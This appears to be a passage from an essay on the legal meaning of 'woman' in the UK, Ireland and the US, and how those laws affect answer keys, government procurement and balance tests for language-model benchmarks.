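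The judgment supports the baseline view less than headlines might suggest. Hodge, Rose and Simler (2025), who wrote it, state that the court's role is to define "woman" only where the Equality Act uses the word. They also rejected a suggestion that the word could have different meanings in different sections of the Act, because employers and service providers need to know whom each duty covers. A supporter of the purpose-relative view could accept both points by arguing that the meaning depends on the statute's purpose, which requires one meaning throughout.

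The UK Supreme Court's ruling in April 2025 shows how a benchmark's answer key can go out of date. Suppose a designer wrote this question in early 2023: "Does the Equality Act 2010 treat a trans woman with a full gender recognition certificate as a woman?" The obvious answer was "yes". The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the Act, had said so in its guidance, and Lady Haldane had just ruled the same way. Since the Supreme Court's ruling, the answer has been "no". A benchmark that still uses the old key will score a model whose training text ends in 2024 above a newer one that answers correctly. If the designer had filed the question under gender bias, the newer model would also look more prejudiced.

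British courts treat such a ruling as explaining what a law has meant all along, so the "yes" of 2023 was, strictly speaking, a legal mistake that almost every official source shared. A benchmark designer can't foresee such a reversal, but can date the question and name the source of the answer.

The change also affected fewer people than a careless answer key would suggest. Hodge and colleagues cite a count of 8,464 people who had obtained a certificate by June 2024. Trans women without one were already not women under the Act before the ruling. With or without a certificate, a trans woman can still claim sex discrimination if someone treats her badly because they perceive her to be a woman. A model that learned only that the Act "doesn't count trans women as women" might wrongly tell her she has no claim.

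Official guidance changed more slowly than the law. The EHRC's old code of practice, quoted in the High Court's *Good Law Project Ltd v EHRC* (2026), advised businesses with single-sex services to treat trans people according to "the gender role in which they present", with some exceptions. A new code came into force in August 2026. According to Scottish Legal News' *EHRC code on single-sex spaces comes into force across Britain*, it advises organising such spaces by biological sex. Scottish Legal News' *Councils resist EHRC single-sex guidance as legal challenges begin* reports that several English councils said they would resist the new code, and that campaigners began legal action to make them comply. A benchmark's correct answers could therefore differ depending on whether its questions are about what the code recommends or what a visitor to a particular council building will find.

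The answer depends on the place, even within the United Kingdom. The Equality Act mostly doesn't apply in Northern Ireland, where the Equality Commission (ECNI) has asked the High Court in Belfast what "sex" means in Northern Ireland's own legislation. ECNI's *Note for the court* (2026) shows that the question was still before the court at the end of May 2026. Solicitors Journal's *The aftermath of the Supreme Court’s ruling on the meaning of ‘sex’* argues that the ruling also leaves open whether British law complies with the European Convention on Human Rights.

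Other countries have chosen different rules. Ireland's Gender Recognition Act 2015 allows an adult to obtain a certificate by making a formal declaration, without medical evidence. The certificate changes the person's gender "for all purposes", the same phrase as in the British Act of 2004. In the United States, President Donald Trump signed the order *Defending Women from Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth to the Federal Government* in January 2025. It defines a female as someone who belongs, at conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell, and women as adult human females, the phrase Byrne defends.

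| Legal source | Is a trans woman with legal recognition of her gender a woman? |
|---|---|
| Equality Act 2010, as the EHRC and the Scottish courts read it before April 2025 | Yes |
| Equality Act 2010, as the Supreme Court has read it since April 2025 | No |
| Ireland's Gender Recognition Act 2015 | Yes, after her own declaration |
| US executive order of January 2025 | No |

The American order directs federal agencies and doesn't change how Americans use the word elsewhere. States also have their own rules. Pew Research Center notes that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court allowed states to restrict trans women and girls from women's and girls' sports.

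None of these laws was written to decide how a benchmark sentence about a person with a prostate should be completed. The American definition depends on reproductive cells, so, like Byrne's, it doesn't by itself determine how to classify that person. A legal baseline suits a test of whether a model correctly states the law in a given place on a given date. For other purposes, a designer who adopts one has to explain, for example, why a UK statute should apply to a model used in Dublin.

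### Governments as customers

Governments also influence the answer by deciding which models they buy. In July 2025 Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers language models that federal agencies purchase. It lists "transgenderism" among the concepts it objects to in models. As an example, it describes a model that told a user not to misgender someone even if doing so would prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts and to be ideologically neutral.

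The White House budget office issued guidance to agencies in December 2025 that concentrates on contracts and documents, such as a description of the model and a way for users to report bad answers. It doesn't specify which answers to questions about gender are correct, so vendors still have to work out what neutrality requires. Under the January order, linking "woman" with female bodies is "biological truth", so a developer who weakened that link would seem to be adding an ideology. Hafner and colleagues consider the link itself an ideology that training has already added. A rule against ideological judgements doesn't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about which judgement is ideological.

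The July order lets developers build in an ideological judgement if the user asked for it or can readily find out about it, and this exception may be more useful than the rule. Supporters of the purpose-relative view ask much the same of test designers. Disclosure would let an agency see that a model uses patients' chosen pronouns by default, but the agency could still refuse to buy the model if it dislikes that default.

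### What developers say about disputed questions

The companies that build the models mostly promise balance. In its *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks its models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe the significant positions on a contested subject fairly. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks for balanced information on contested questions and neutral terms instead of loaded ones, but warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue.

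These policies give a workable answer when a user asks whether trans women are women. A model can explain Byrne's definition, Jenkins's two concepts and the Supreme Court's ruling, and let the user judge. The policies are much less helpful when a user asks for a referral letter about Dana. The letter normally needs a pronoun, and a model can't balance the views by using both "she" and "he". It could avoid pronouns, but Dana may take that as a refusal to call her "she". Neutral terms are also hard to find, because some readers take "people with a prostate" as a plain description and others take it as a political statement.

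A benchmark can test for balance without an agreed definition of "woman". In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of this kind, which gives a model pairs of prompts from opposing political positions and compares how well it responds to each. A designer could ask a model to write the best case that "woman" means "adult human female", then the best case that it refers to an identity, and check whether both essays are equally thorough. People on either side could accept equal treatment of the two arguments as the baseline.

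Such a test would cover only what a model does when someone asks it to argue. A model could write two excellent essays and still call Dana "he" in her letter. The designer also has to choose which positions to pair. Neither essay would cover Haslanger's definition, which depends on subordination, so a model that could not explain it would lose no marks.
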